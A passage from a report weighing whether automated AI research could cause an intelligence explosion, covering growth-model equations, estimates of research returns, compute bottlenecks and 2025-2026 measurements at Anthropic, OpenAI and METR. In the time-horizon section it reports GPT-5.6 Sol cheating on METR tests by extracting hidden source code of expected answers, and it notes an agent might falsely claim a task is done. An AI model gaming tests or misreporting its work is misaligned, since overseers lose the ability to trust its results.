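This goes further than the Darwin Gödel Machine in one respect, because the changes affect how a model learns and therefore its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned. But the agent does not improve itself, because the model it trains is far too small to take over the research and the agent's own model stays the same. For the agent to improve itself, the same changes would have to work on the largest models, where a single test takes far more than five minutes on one chip. Karpathy did find that the changes carried over to a model twice as deep, which is encouraging, but that model is still far smaller than the largest ones.

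Human researchers run into diminishing returns on this kind of problem too. Since 2024, programmers have competed to train a version of NanoGPT, a small model based on Karpathy's teaching code, to a fixed standard in the shortest time. In about eight months they cut the record from 45 minutes to three. Over the next six months it fell by only a few percent, until new ideas led to faster progress again.

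### Why gains taper

A model that stays the same while it improves a program will find fewer useful changes over time. Suppose it can find 100 such changes, and each round finds a tenth of those that remain. The first round finds ten, the tenth about four, and the thirtieth about half of one on average. A better model can find more changes in total, but the number found per round declines in the same way. Later rounds can find more than earlier ones only if each round makes more new changes possible than it uses up.

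The Darwin Gödel Machine did something like this on a small scale, since its agents kept improving after the fixed improver had slowed down. But new tools can extend the list only so far if the model that uses them never changes. AlphaEvolve shows a similar pattern within a single mathematical problem. Its early search programs were good at making large gains from a poor starting point, and its later ones at fine-tuning solutions that were already close to the best.

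Cunningham and colleagues add another reason. AI may become very good at some kinds of optimisation, such as making code run faster, without becoming equally good at finding new kinds of algorithms. The easy improvements would then come quickly, but the rest of the research would slow the whole process. The recent systems described here are all strongest where a quick automatic test can show whether a change is an improvement.

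The clearest way to lengthen the list is to train a better model, but that makes each round much slower. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced a new agent about every four hours, while improvements from AlphaEvolve take months to reach its successor. Zhang and colleagues would like future versions of the Darwin Gödel Machine to rewrite their own training code and produce new models. They left this out because of the cost, so their experiment could not test whether a system that also retrains its model would gain more in later rounds than in earlier ones.

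## Automated AI research: the economists' model

If a system also retrains its model, whether its gains would grow in later rounds depends on how much each better model adds to research and how much harder the remaining problems have become. In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published an equation that includes both effects to explain growth in whole economies. Several groups have since applied it to AI.

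### Jones's equation

Let *A* be algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when half the compute is enough to reach a given level of ability, and let *L* be the number of researchers. In Jones's model, the percentage growth of *A* is

*δ* · *L*^λ ÷ *A*^β

where ^ means "to the power of" and *δ* is a constant for the productivity of each researcher.

As Ord explains, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. If λ is 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 52 percent faster. β accounts for ideas getting harder to find. If β is 0.4, the same number of researchers make progress about 24 percent more slowly each time *A* doubles. A fixed number of researchers will therefore keep slowing down, and steady growth requires more and more of them.

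The ratio λ/β is called the *returns to research effort*, or r. When progress is steady, r is the number of times efficiency doubles while research effort doubles once.

If AI systems do all the research, the number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its compute and on how efficiently they use it. Each doubling of *A* therefore also doubles the workforce, even if the company buys no new chips. To keep progress steady, the workforce would have to grow by 1/r of a doubling each time *A* doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because the workforce grows by more than that, and slows if r is below 1, because it grows by less.

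Because *L* is now proportional to *A*, the percentage growth of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β), and each doubling takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows two cases in which λ is 0.6 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Rise in efficiency | β = 0.4, r = 1.5: each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last | β = 0.8, r = 0.75: each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last |
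|---|---|---|
| 32-fold | 1 year 11 months | 3 years 4 months |
| About 1,000-fold | 2 years 11 months | 10 years |
| About 1 million-fold | 3 years 7 months | 50 years |

In the first case, efficiency becomes infinite after 3 years and 10 months, unless a minimum generation time or some other limit prevents it.

Papers use the letter r for different quantities. Ord uses it for 1 + λ − β, the exponent that the first section of this report called *p*, rather than for the ratio. Both quantities pass 1 when λ equals β, but otherwise they differ. In the first case of the table, the ratio is 1.5 and Ord's r is 1.2.

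### The jump at the moment of automation

The table leaves out how much the research workforce grows when AI takes over. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) a day. In tests on AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the daily total by 500,000 gives 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The leading companies now employ thousands. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as top researchers would cost no more to run than today's models.

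In Jones's equation, a workforce 1,000 times larger makes progress 63 times as fast if λ is 0.6. In the table's second case, that pace would then fall by 13 percent with each doubling and return to its original level after about 30 doublings. So an r below 1 would not by itself rule out an enormous burst of progress.

The equation is hard to trust this far, though. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) point out that Jones designed it for economies in which research and productivity grow by a few percent a year. The equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so it implies that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Real researchers have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Philip Trammell, an economist, has proposed a version in which the existing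 level of technology limits how much progress extra researchers can add, but its parameters are harder to estimate.

The equation also describes growth in the number of researchers, not in their intelligence. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" and regards it as a rough lower bound, because AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. Ho and Whitfill note that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would achieve very little. But they add that r might be lower if progress were measured by intelligence, which has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency.

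### Estimates of r

Thorstad's figure for chips, an eighteenfold rise in research effort between 1971 and 2014, comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and two colleagues.

But ideas can get harder to find while r stays above 1. The eighteenfold increase in chip research was just over four doublings, and in the same period the number of transistors on the best chips doubled about 21 times, so r for chips was about 5. American crop yields have about doubled since 1960, while research on them grew several times over, so r for crops was well below 1. Since r differs so much between industries, these examples don't establish its value for AI.

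Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, argued that past progress in AI algorithms suggests r could be high enough for software to keep accelerating on fixed hardware. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden then simulated this acceleration in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, holding compute constant and letting research labour grow in proportion to software quality. Both papers, as Davidson and Houlden say, draw heavily on the same set of estimates from 2024, so the second does not independently support the first.

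Ho and Whitfill made new estimates of r for computer vision, language models and *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error. They measured research effort by the number of papers published in each field, and compared its growth with the growth of algorithmic efficiency. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 percent range for language models, about 1.1 to 3.2, starts just above the threshold. The ranges for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, include values on both sides of it.

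Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort. Language models use *residual connections*, which pass information around layers of a network. Researchers developed these largely for computer vision, so work on vision helped language models without appearing in the count. Ho and Whitfill also lacked year-by-year figures for efficiency, so they had to assume that it grew at a constant rate.

They made a second calculation from OpenAI's growth after the release of ChatGPT. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language models roughly tripled. If compute counts for two thirds of research effort, r is about 0.96. This method leaves out research done elsewhere, such as at universities, which has probably grown more slowly. Including it would raise r.

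Chan and colleagues add that these estimates come from years in which compute grew very fast. Some apparent software improvements may have worked only because of that growth, in which case r would be lower on fixed hardware. On the other hand, most estimates omit improvements made after the main training run, such as better tools. The estimates also concern the compute needed to train a model, while the number of automated researchers depends directly on the compute needed to run one. Nobody knows whether r is similar for both.

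### Tenfold progress in a year and a half

Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half if r stayed at the level of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates and no bottleneck appeared.

They average the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency takes 76 percent as long as the one before. They put the first doubling at 4.5 months. The first nine doublings then take 17 months, and by the end the pace has risen slightly more than tenfold.

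A λ of 1.40 is odd because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of progress, although λ is supposed to represent duplicated work and should be at most 1. The average r is about 1.39. With the same r, the pace increases tenfold after 23 months if λ is 1 and after 37 months if λ is 0.6. The starting pace also matters. If efficiency only triples each year, as some estimates suggest, the first doubling takes about seven and a half months and the original 17 months increase to 29.

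All these periods are still short, and the calculation leaves out the jump in the workforce, which would speed up progress. The bigger question is whether anything else would slow it.

### Compute for experiments

Researchers test ideas about AI by training models, which uses compute. A workforce a thousand times larger would have to share the same chips.

How much this matters depends on the *elasticity of substitution* between compute and labour. If it is 2, a company uses 2 percent more compute per employee when wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute. If the elasticity is above 1, extra labour can replace missing compute, for example by choosing experiments more carefully, but if it is below 1, extra labour helps less and less. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) work out what explosive growth in algorithms requires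 when compute is fixed.

| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for explosive growth |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r is above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r multiplied by labour's weight in research is above 1 |
| Below 1 | Ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve (β is below 0) |

The last condition is very demanding. If ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible. The middle condition is also demanding, because Ho and Whitfill give labour a weight of about one third, so their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 would fall to between 0.4 and 0.6.

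Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity with 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. When they treated compute as a quantity of calculation, they got 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace it. When they counted experiments close to the size of the largest models, they got −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour cannot replace such experiments at all.

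The two results differ because compute got cheaper while the largest models got bigger. The price of a calculation fell steeply relative to wages, and companies bought far more compute per employee, as they would if compute could replace labor. But the cost of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, and companies still spent a growing share of their money on these experiments, which suggests that they could not do without them.

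The data are too weak to decide between these results. The staff numbers don't distinguish researchers from salespeople. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training every year. The second result could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed over time, though a constant ratio other than a third would make little difference.

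Even if compute and labour are hard to substitute, a large acceleration may be possible. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson uses a standard formula with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.83. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would then speed up software progress by at most about 30-fold. That rules out a mathematical singularity, but a year's progress would take only about twelve days. However, the limit is very sensitive to the elasticity. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, the same formula allows only a doubling of speed.

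In the discussion of the post, a reader objected that the ratio of labour to compute has already varied by orders of magnitude without either becoming a hard limit. Davidson found this persuasive against the simple formula, but less persuasive if researchers need experiments near the size of the largest models.

AI researchers might learn to predict from small experiments what will work in large ones, as human researchers already do to some extent. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed ability of this kind doesn't affect whether an explosion happens, even if researchers can learn from models a thousandth of the size, so the ability would have to keep improving. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs. But better algorithms improve the largest models just as much, so the saving helps only if experiments don't have to keep up with those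 models.

### Scale, data, human tasks and training time

Some algorithms bring large gains only with a lot of compute. The *transformer*, the design behind today's language models, is an example, since its gains are fairly small at smaller scales. Hans Gundlach and colleagues, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), estimated that efficiency in the main stage of training rose 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones.

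Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case, in which ability equals training compute multiplied by either efficiency or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises ability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further, even to a million, adds nothing until the company gets more compute. But companies may have found algorithms that suit large scale because they were scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of the compute they have, though nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

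Data could also run short. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly after 2028 to support even the present rate of progress. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from automatic checks, so they depend less on human text. Some AI research can also be checked automatically, as in Karpathy's experiments, but biology often requires slow and costly experiments. The effect of a data shortage depends on how much past progress came from better data, which Ho and Whitfill want to test by experiment.

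Tasks that only humans can do are a bottleneck of the kind Thorstad describes, but their share of the work may shrink as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates two effects of better technology, which lets the same compute run more AI researchers and reduces the share of tasks that need a human. If each 1 percent improvement in technology reduces the human share by 0.5 percent, a hundredfold improvement would cut a 10 percent share to 1 percent and raise the limit on the overall speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. The paper leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, so it deals only with whether AI can replace human labour.

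Training runs also take time, at present three months or more for some of the largest models. Companies can keep improving a model after its main training run, and more efficient training could shorten the run itself. But a company that uses the efficiency to shorten a run gives up some of the improvement it could have made to the model. If training becomes ten times as efficient, a company can train an equally good model in nine days instead of ninety, or spend ninety days training a much better one.

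### Software, chip design and chip production

These bottlenecks apply to a loop through software alone, in which AI finds better algorithms and companies use them almost immediately. In a second loop, AI helps design better chips, which companies then have to manufacture. In a third, AI helps produce more chips, either by automating factories or by earning money that pays for them. This loop takes longest because it requires new factories, power stations and data centres.

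*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), by Davidson and three colleagues, shows that such loops can together produce acceleration even when none could alone. Suppose a 1 percent improvement in either software or chips speeds up further progress in its own field by 0.7 percent and in the other field by 0.4 percent. Progress in either field alone would fizzle out. But if both improve by 1 percent, progress in each speeds up by 1.1 percent, which is enough for growth to accelerate. According to Chan and colleagues, the paper also finds that sufficiently fast automation of software and hardware research could in principle overcome tasks that are hard to automate.

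The loop through money already exists within single companies, which buy more chips as their revenue grows. The world's total stock of AI computing power has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. Local opposition can slow this growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that at least 20 American data centre projects were cancelled in the first three months of 2026. A software explosion might be over before any new factory opened, so the slower loops matter most if software progress stalls for lack of compute.

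### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues use the available figures to estimate whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration without growth in human labour or compute. They assume that research effort and algorithmic efficiency have both been tripling each year, which makes r equal to 1. They estimate from past models' scores that doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

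For acceleration to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must then double research effort again. Each point must therefore increase research effort by about 15 percent in their approximation, or nearly 17 percent with compounding. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so adopting it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

No one has measured this effect directly. Cunningham and colleagues estimate it roughly from the 16-point gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave no clear uplift at the start of this period and use the fourfold uplift that Anthropic's staff later reported in a survey. A fourfold rise over 16 points is 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold. Meeting the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold uplift.

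Small changes to the inputs can reverse the result. The table uses compounding throughout.

| Assumption | Gain needed per ECI point | Estimated gain per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| Values used by Cunningham and colleagues | 17% | 9% |
| Efficiency rises tenfold a year, not threefold | 8% | 9% |
| Efficiency rises 2.5-fold a year | 20% | 9% |
| The real uplift is twofold | 17% | 4% |
| The whole fourfold uplift came in the last 8 points | 17% | 19% |

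Tenfold yearly progress is a serious estimate, which Anson Ho published in 2026 for all stages of training combined. But the fourfold uplift is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. It also measures how much faster people work with AI. Research depends on compute too, so the overall gain in research is probably smaller.

The other inputs are also uncertain. At OpenAI, the share of research compute that goes to coding agents grew 100-fold in six months, so research effort may now be growing much faster than threefold a year, which would make r lower. The figure of 4.5 points assumes that better algorithms raise a model's score just as extra compute does, but Gundlach's results cast doubt on this. A difference of one ECI point is also smaller than the margin of error for a typical model.

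The last row of the table seems to me the most important, because the gain per point has almost certainly been rising. Cunningham and colleagues also think it has been rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped research far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can stay below the threshold even after the newest models have passed it. Chan and colleagues conclude that the newest systems are probably approaching the threshold.

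Another estimate of the gain uses older data, which suggest that one more ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of the same AI. The gain per point is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes to running AI. Even at 30 percent, the share would have to be about half for the gain to reach 15 percent. No company publishes the share, and Cunningham and colleagues think it is still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. This makes it less likely that progress is already self-sustaining, though the share could rise quickly.

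### Why narrow abilities could accelerate alone

The feedback loop requires AI to get better only at AI research, not at medicine, management or anything else that people pay for. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate *narrow* abilities, which help to improve algorithms, from *broad* ones, which affect the wider economy. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in algorithms includes only narrow abilities.

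Narrow abilities are likely to improve first, because their results are usually easier to check automatically. Broad abilities may depend on data that better algorithms can't supply, such as the results of medical trials. AI could then advance rapidly in programming and mathematics while its effect on the rest of the economy grew slowly.

A narrow acceleration may also stop early, even if it looks like the start of an explosion at first. This can happen once the parts of training that AI can't improve take up most of the time. Some processes are also close to a natural limit. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's full capacity can at most double its speed on that chip.

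Narrow progress could still spread. A system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, or to keep learning while people use it. Either discovery would help in fields where data are scarce, so the acceleration would extend beyond programming and mathematics.

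## What AI companies and outside testers measured in 2025 and 2026

The economists' model depends on how much each new AI model adds to the research behind the next one, a number with no established value. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside testers published considerable evidence relevant to it. They counted the work AI does, tested how long a task it can manage, asked how much faster people work with it, and tracked how quickly the models improve. Only the speed of improvement shows whether the feedback loop is having an effect, and until November 2026 that speed seemed to have changed much less than the other measures.

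### The share of the work

Anthropic's best-known figure is the share of its merged code written by its model Claude, which was over 80 percent in May 2026. Chan and colleagues report that the share was in the low single digits in January 2025. Merged code is code that has gone into the company's software, so the figure leaves out failed attempts. It can overstate Claude's share of the work, because typing was never most of a researcher's job. If someone spends a day deciding on a change and then has Claude write it, all of that code counts as Claude's.

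In September Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale by Epoch AI. As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes, the scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a human supervises. Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent of the work was at AL3 or higher, but none was at AL5, where Claude would also have to find the problem and put the solution into use.

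Anthropic based the index on Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. A model might overrate work done by similar models, or accept an agent's false claim to have finished a task. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that using AI to judge AI's work is risky and that no standard method exists.

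AI's share of the work can also rise without AI taking over any tasks from people. Suppose a team does 100 tasks a month, then gives Claude another 35 that nobody would have bothered to do before. Claude now leads 26 percent of the team's work, but the people still do the same 100 tasks. In August, about 30,000 agents were running at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, and their work probably included some extra tasks like these.

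OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In mid-August the company's agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour in the research organisation. This figure includes time agents spend on approaches that fail. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that it measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

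### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the length of the tasks they can complete. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), it timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50 percent *time horizon* is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model may need only a few minutes for a task that takes a person three hours.

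Timothy B. Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists the time horizons of successive leading models: 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, a LessWrong post, *metr time horizons now 10x year*, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, doubling every three and a half months or slightly longer. Before 2024, they had grown threefold a year, doubling about every seven and a half months. The post predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable part of companies' compute.

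The horizon depends heavily on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes at a 50 percent success rate, but only 27 minutes at 80 percent, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. The shorter horizon is more relevant to someone who needs dependable work.

METR's method also stops working once models can do the longest tasks, because METR can find the length at which a model starts to fail only if the model fails enough tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take a person 16 hours or more, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* explains, so METR considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The range of uncertainty for Opus 4.6 already ran from 5 to 66 hours, and METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours.

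Cheating also makes the time horizon harder to measure. In June, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model it had tested in the same way. On one task, for example, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Its estimated horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treated such attempts. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled METR's next update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. The rapid growth up to early 2026 is well established, but since then the time horizon has been a poor guide to whether progress is speeding up.

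### Real research tasks

METR's tasks are self-contained and easy to check. Lee notes that in an office, one task often depends on another, the goal may change halfway through, and people may disagree about whether the result is good. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, estimates how often agents complete its researchers' own tasks unaided.

| Human time the task would take | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
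|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Results also varied by type of work. Agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but in 25 percent of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. In its September report, OpenAI wrote that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours over the previous six months.

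OpenAI warned that part of the improvement may reflect which tasks researchers choose to delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). Researchers may have learned what agents are good at and given them more of it, which would overstate the improvement, or they may have become more willing to delegate harder tasks of the same length, which would understate it.

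The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks these figures undermine the case for an imminent intelligence explosion. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling far shorter tasks than METR's tests suggest, and that the gap is growing. The table supports him on the size of the gap. If agents at OpenAI complete 46 percent of tasks of two to four hours, their 50 percent horizon is probably no more than about three hours. Half a year earlier, METR had put Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more.

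The rate of growth also depends on which success rate is measured. In October agents succeeded more often at tasks of four to eight hours than they had in March at tasks half as long, so the length of task at which they succeed about a quarter of the time more than doubled in seven months. At 80 percent success, Naam finds that growth from June to October was dramatically slower than the forecasts. Both can be true if agents have got much better at long tasks they used to fail, but only slightly more dependable on short ones. An agent that succeeds one time in three is already useful when a program can check the result, because the company can run it ten times, but it may take more time than it saves if a person has to read every failed attempt.

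The measured speed-up also depends on how much the starting program has already been improved. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program run faster. The average speed-up rose from about 3-fold to about 52-fold within roughly a year. METR ran a similar test on NanoGPT, the program that volunteers have been speeding up since 2024, but started from a version the volunteers had already improved 78 times. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that each of six models could spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made the program about 1 and 1.5 percent faster, respectively.

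METR estimated that human contributors spend about $2,500 of working time on each 1 percent, much of it on ideas that fail. It then calculated an *expenditure horizon*, the budget below which spending on an AI produces more progress than spending on a human. The horizon ranged from zero to $3,300 across the six models. The estimate of human costs is very uncertain, but the test is closer to the work that matters for an intelligence explosion, because leading companies have already made the easy improvements to their own training programs.

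Open-ended research is harder still. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote those papers rejected both results. The study covered only two cases, and the researchers may have preferred their own approach. Still, the outcome fits OpenAI's finding that agents are much better at carrying out research than at judging it.

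### How much faster people work

In 2025 METR ran the best-known trial of whether AI speeds up programmers. IBM's *本当にAIでコーディングが速くなりますか？* describes how 16 experienced developers listed real tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and METR randomly chose the tasks on which they could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them 24 percent faster, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20 percent faster.

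Most of them used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which are now so out of date that the slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools. But the trial is a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, and most of the recent figures on uplift are impressions. Anthropic's staff reported a fourfold uplift in the survey that Cunningham and colleagues used in their calculation. In Slack polls in October, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months before.

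METR considered these polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little effort and one person's gain is not the whole company's gain. OpenAI asked its researchers a better question, which was what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its compute. If a team of ten would accept losing four people, then six people with agents do about as much as ten without, an uplift of about 1.7-fold per person. That is far below 12-fold, though the answers are still guesses about an imaginary choice and the two companies may differ.

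### The pace at Anthropic

The public record shows little sign that models are improving faster, as they should be if AI has greatly sped up research. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. ixbt's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version of the index. That is 17 percent faster, while a doubling would be 28 points a year.

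In September, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the technical report accompanying the model, found no sustained doubling of the pace due to AI. METR (2026) contributed a short assessment to the card based on preliminary testing, and Anthropic could review and edit it. METR also carried out a much larger investigation from 12 August to 29 October. It examined Anthropic's internal data, including the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff.

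*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main findings of METR's report, which was published on 5 November. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the company's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. From all the evidence, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3.

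METR was confident that the company had not simply begun to increase its training compute faster. It attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, about 80 percent according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though it was very uncertain. If AI accounts for 80 percent of a doubling, AI alone has made progress about 1.8 times as fast. This is just short of the sustained doubling that Anthropic had not found in September, so the two results are closer than they seem.

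The report is the best evidence so far that the loop has begun to work. METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so its conclusions are unlikely to reflect its own hopes. But outsiders can't check most of the report's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to remove anything confidential and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the removals. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help others go faster, and that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

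METR itself notes that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on other tasks. Progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make later progress look fast by comparison.

A deeper objection resembles Chalmers's warning about rescaling. Gregory Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI ability, unlike temperature, has no measure with units of constant size. If points near the top of the index are easier to gain than those further down, progress on the index will speed up even when progress in ability does not. A single score also hides differences between fields. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

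### One company and the frontier

Anthropic doubled its pace while the public index rose much as before. The two measures differ partly because METR counted models that Anthropic had not released. Mowshowitz explains that the public models alone could be read as a steady trend with one jump, at Mythos. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had estimated a 1.7-fold acceleration, and the estimate rose to 1.9-fold when METR added newer internal models. Both figures estimate the same acceleration from different sets of models, so they don't show the pace rising from one month to the next.

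The public index also tracks whichever company is ahead, so a company that starts behind can improve twice as fast for a year, catch up, and hardly change the leading score. METR studied only Anthropic, and OpenAI's gain of 16.4 points a year suggests that OpenAI has sped up much less. Naam relies mainly on data from OpenAI and Google because Anthropic has not released comparable data on real tasks. So the strongest evidence for acceleration and the strongest evidence against it come from different companies.

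Even a true doubling would mean only two years of progress in one, well short of an intelligence explosion, which Chan and colleagues define as years of progress in months. The doubling could also be a one-time increase from the adoption of coding agents, after which the pace levels off. It also does not show that progress has crossed the 15 percent threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic's compute kept growing throughout. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress in the next twelve months, but it was not confident in this conclusion, and its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

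### Why twelvefold productivity can mean twofold progress

Suppose half the time needed to improve a model is spent on work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half on waiting for training runs and on decisions that only people can make. Improving the model then takes 54 percent as long, so progress is 1.85 times as fast. Thorstad describes this kind of bottleneck, and OpenAI wrote in September that the tasks hardest to automate will take up a growing share of researchers' effort. The actual proportions are unknown, but the example shows that the Slack polls and METR's estimate could both be right.

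Because ideas get harder to find, a company also needs more research effort each year to keep up its pace. The figures used by Cunningham and colleagues imply that effort has to triple annually. At that rate, a company that hired no one and bought no chips would slow down even if AI doubled its research effort within the year. Some of AI's contribution therefore only maintains the pace, replacing growth in effort that would otherwise have to come from people and hardware.

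Some of the extra effort at OpenAI went into safety and alignment, where documented work rose by 77 percent between January and September, partly because existing researchers moved into it. The company also paused some of its training in the summer. More experiments help only if they are the right ones, and TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software engineering* notes that OpenAI's measures of research activity, though rising, do not by themselves establish faster scientific progress.

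So far, people have come up with most of the main ideas behind new AI models. OpenAI asked its researchers who had thought of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. Those who worked on the first, largest stage of training credited people with all the ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some of them described ideas they had developed in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent. One said that his idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers who worked on later training and on safety monitoring credited people with all the main ideas in both models.

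Humans may not stay better than AI at judging research ideas. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that in some situations AI is already better than human experts at predicting which ideas will succeed. One OpenAI researcher thought he was still better than AI at judging which ideas deserve attention, but had no confidence that this would remain true for long.

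## Two views of the coming decade: AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

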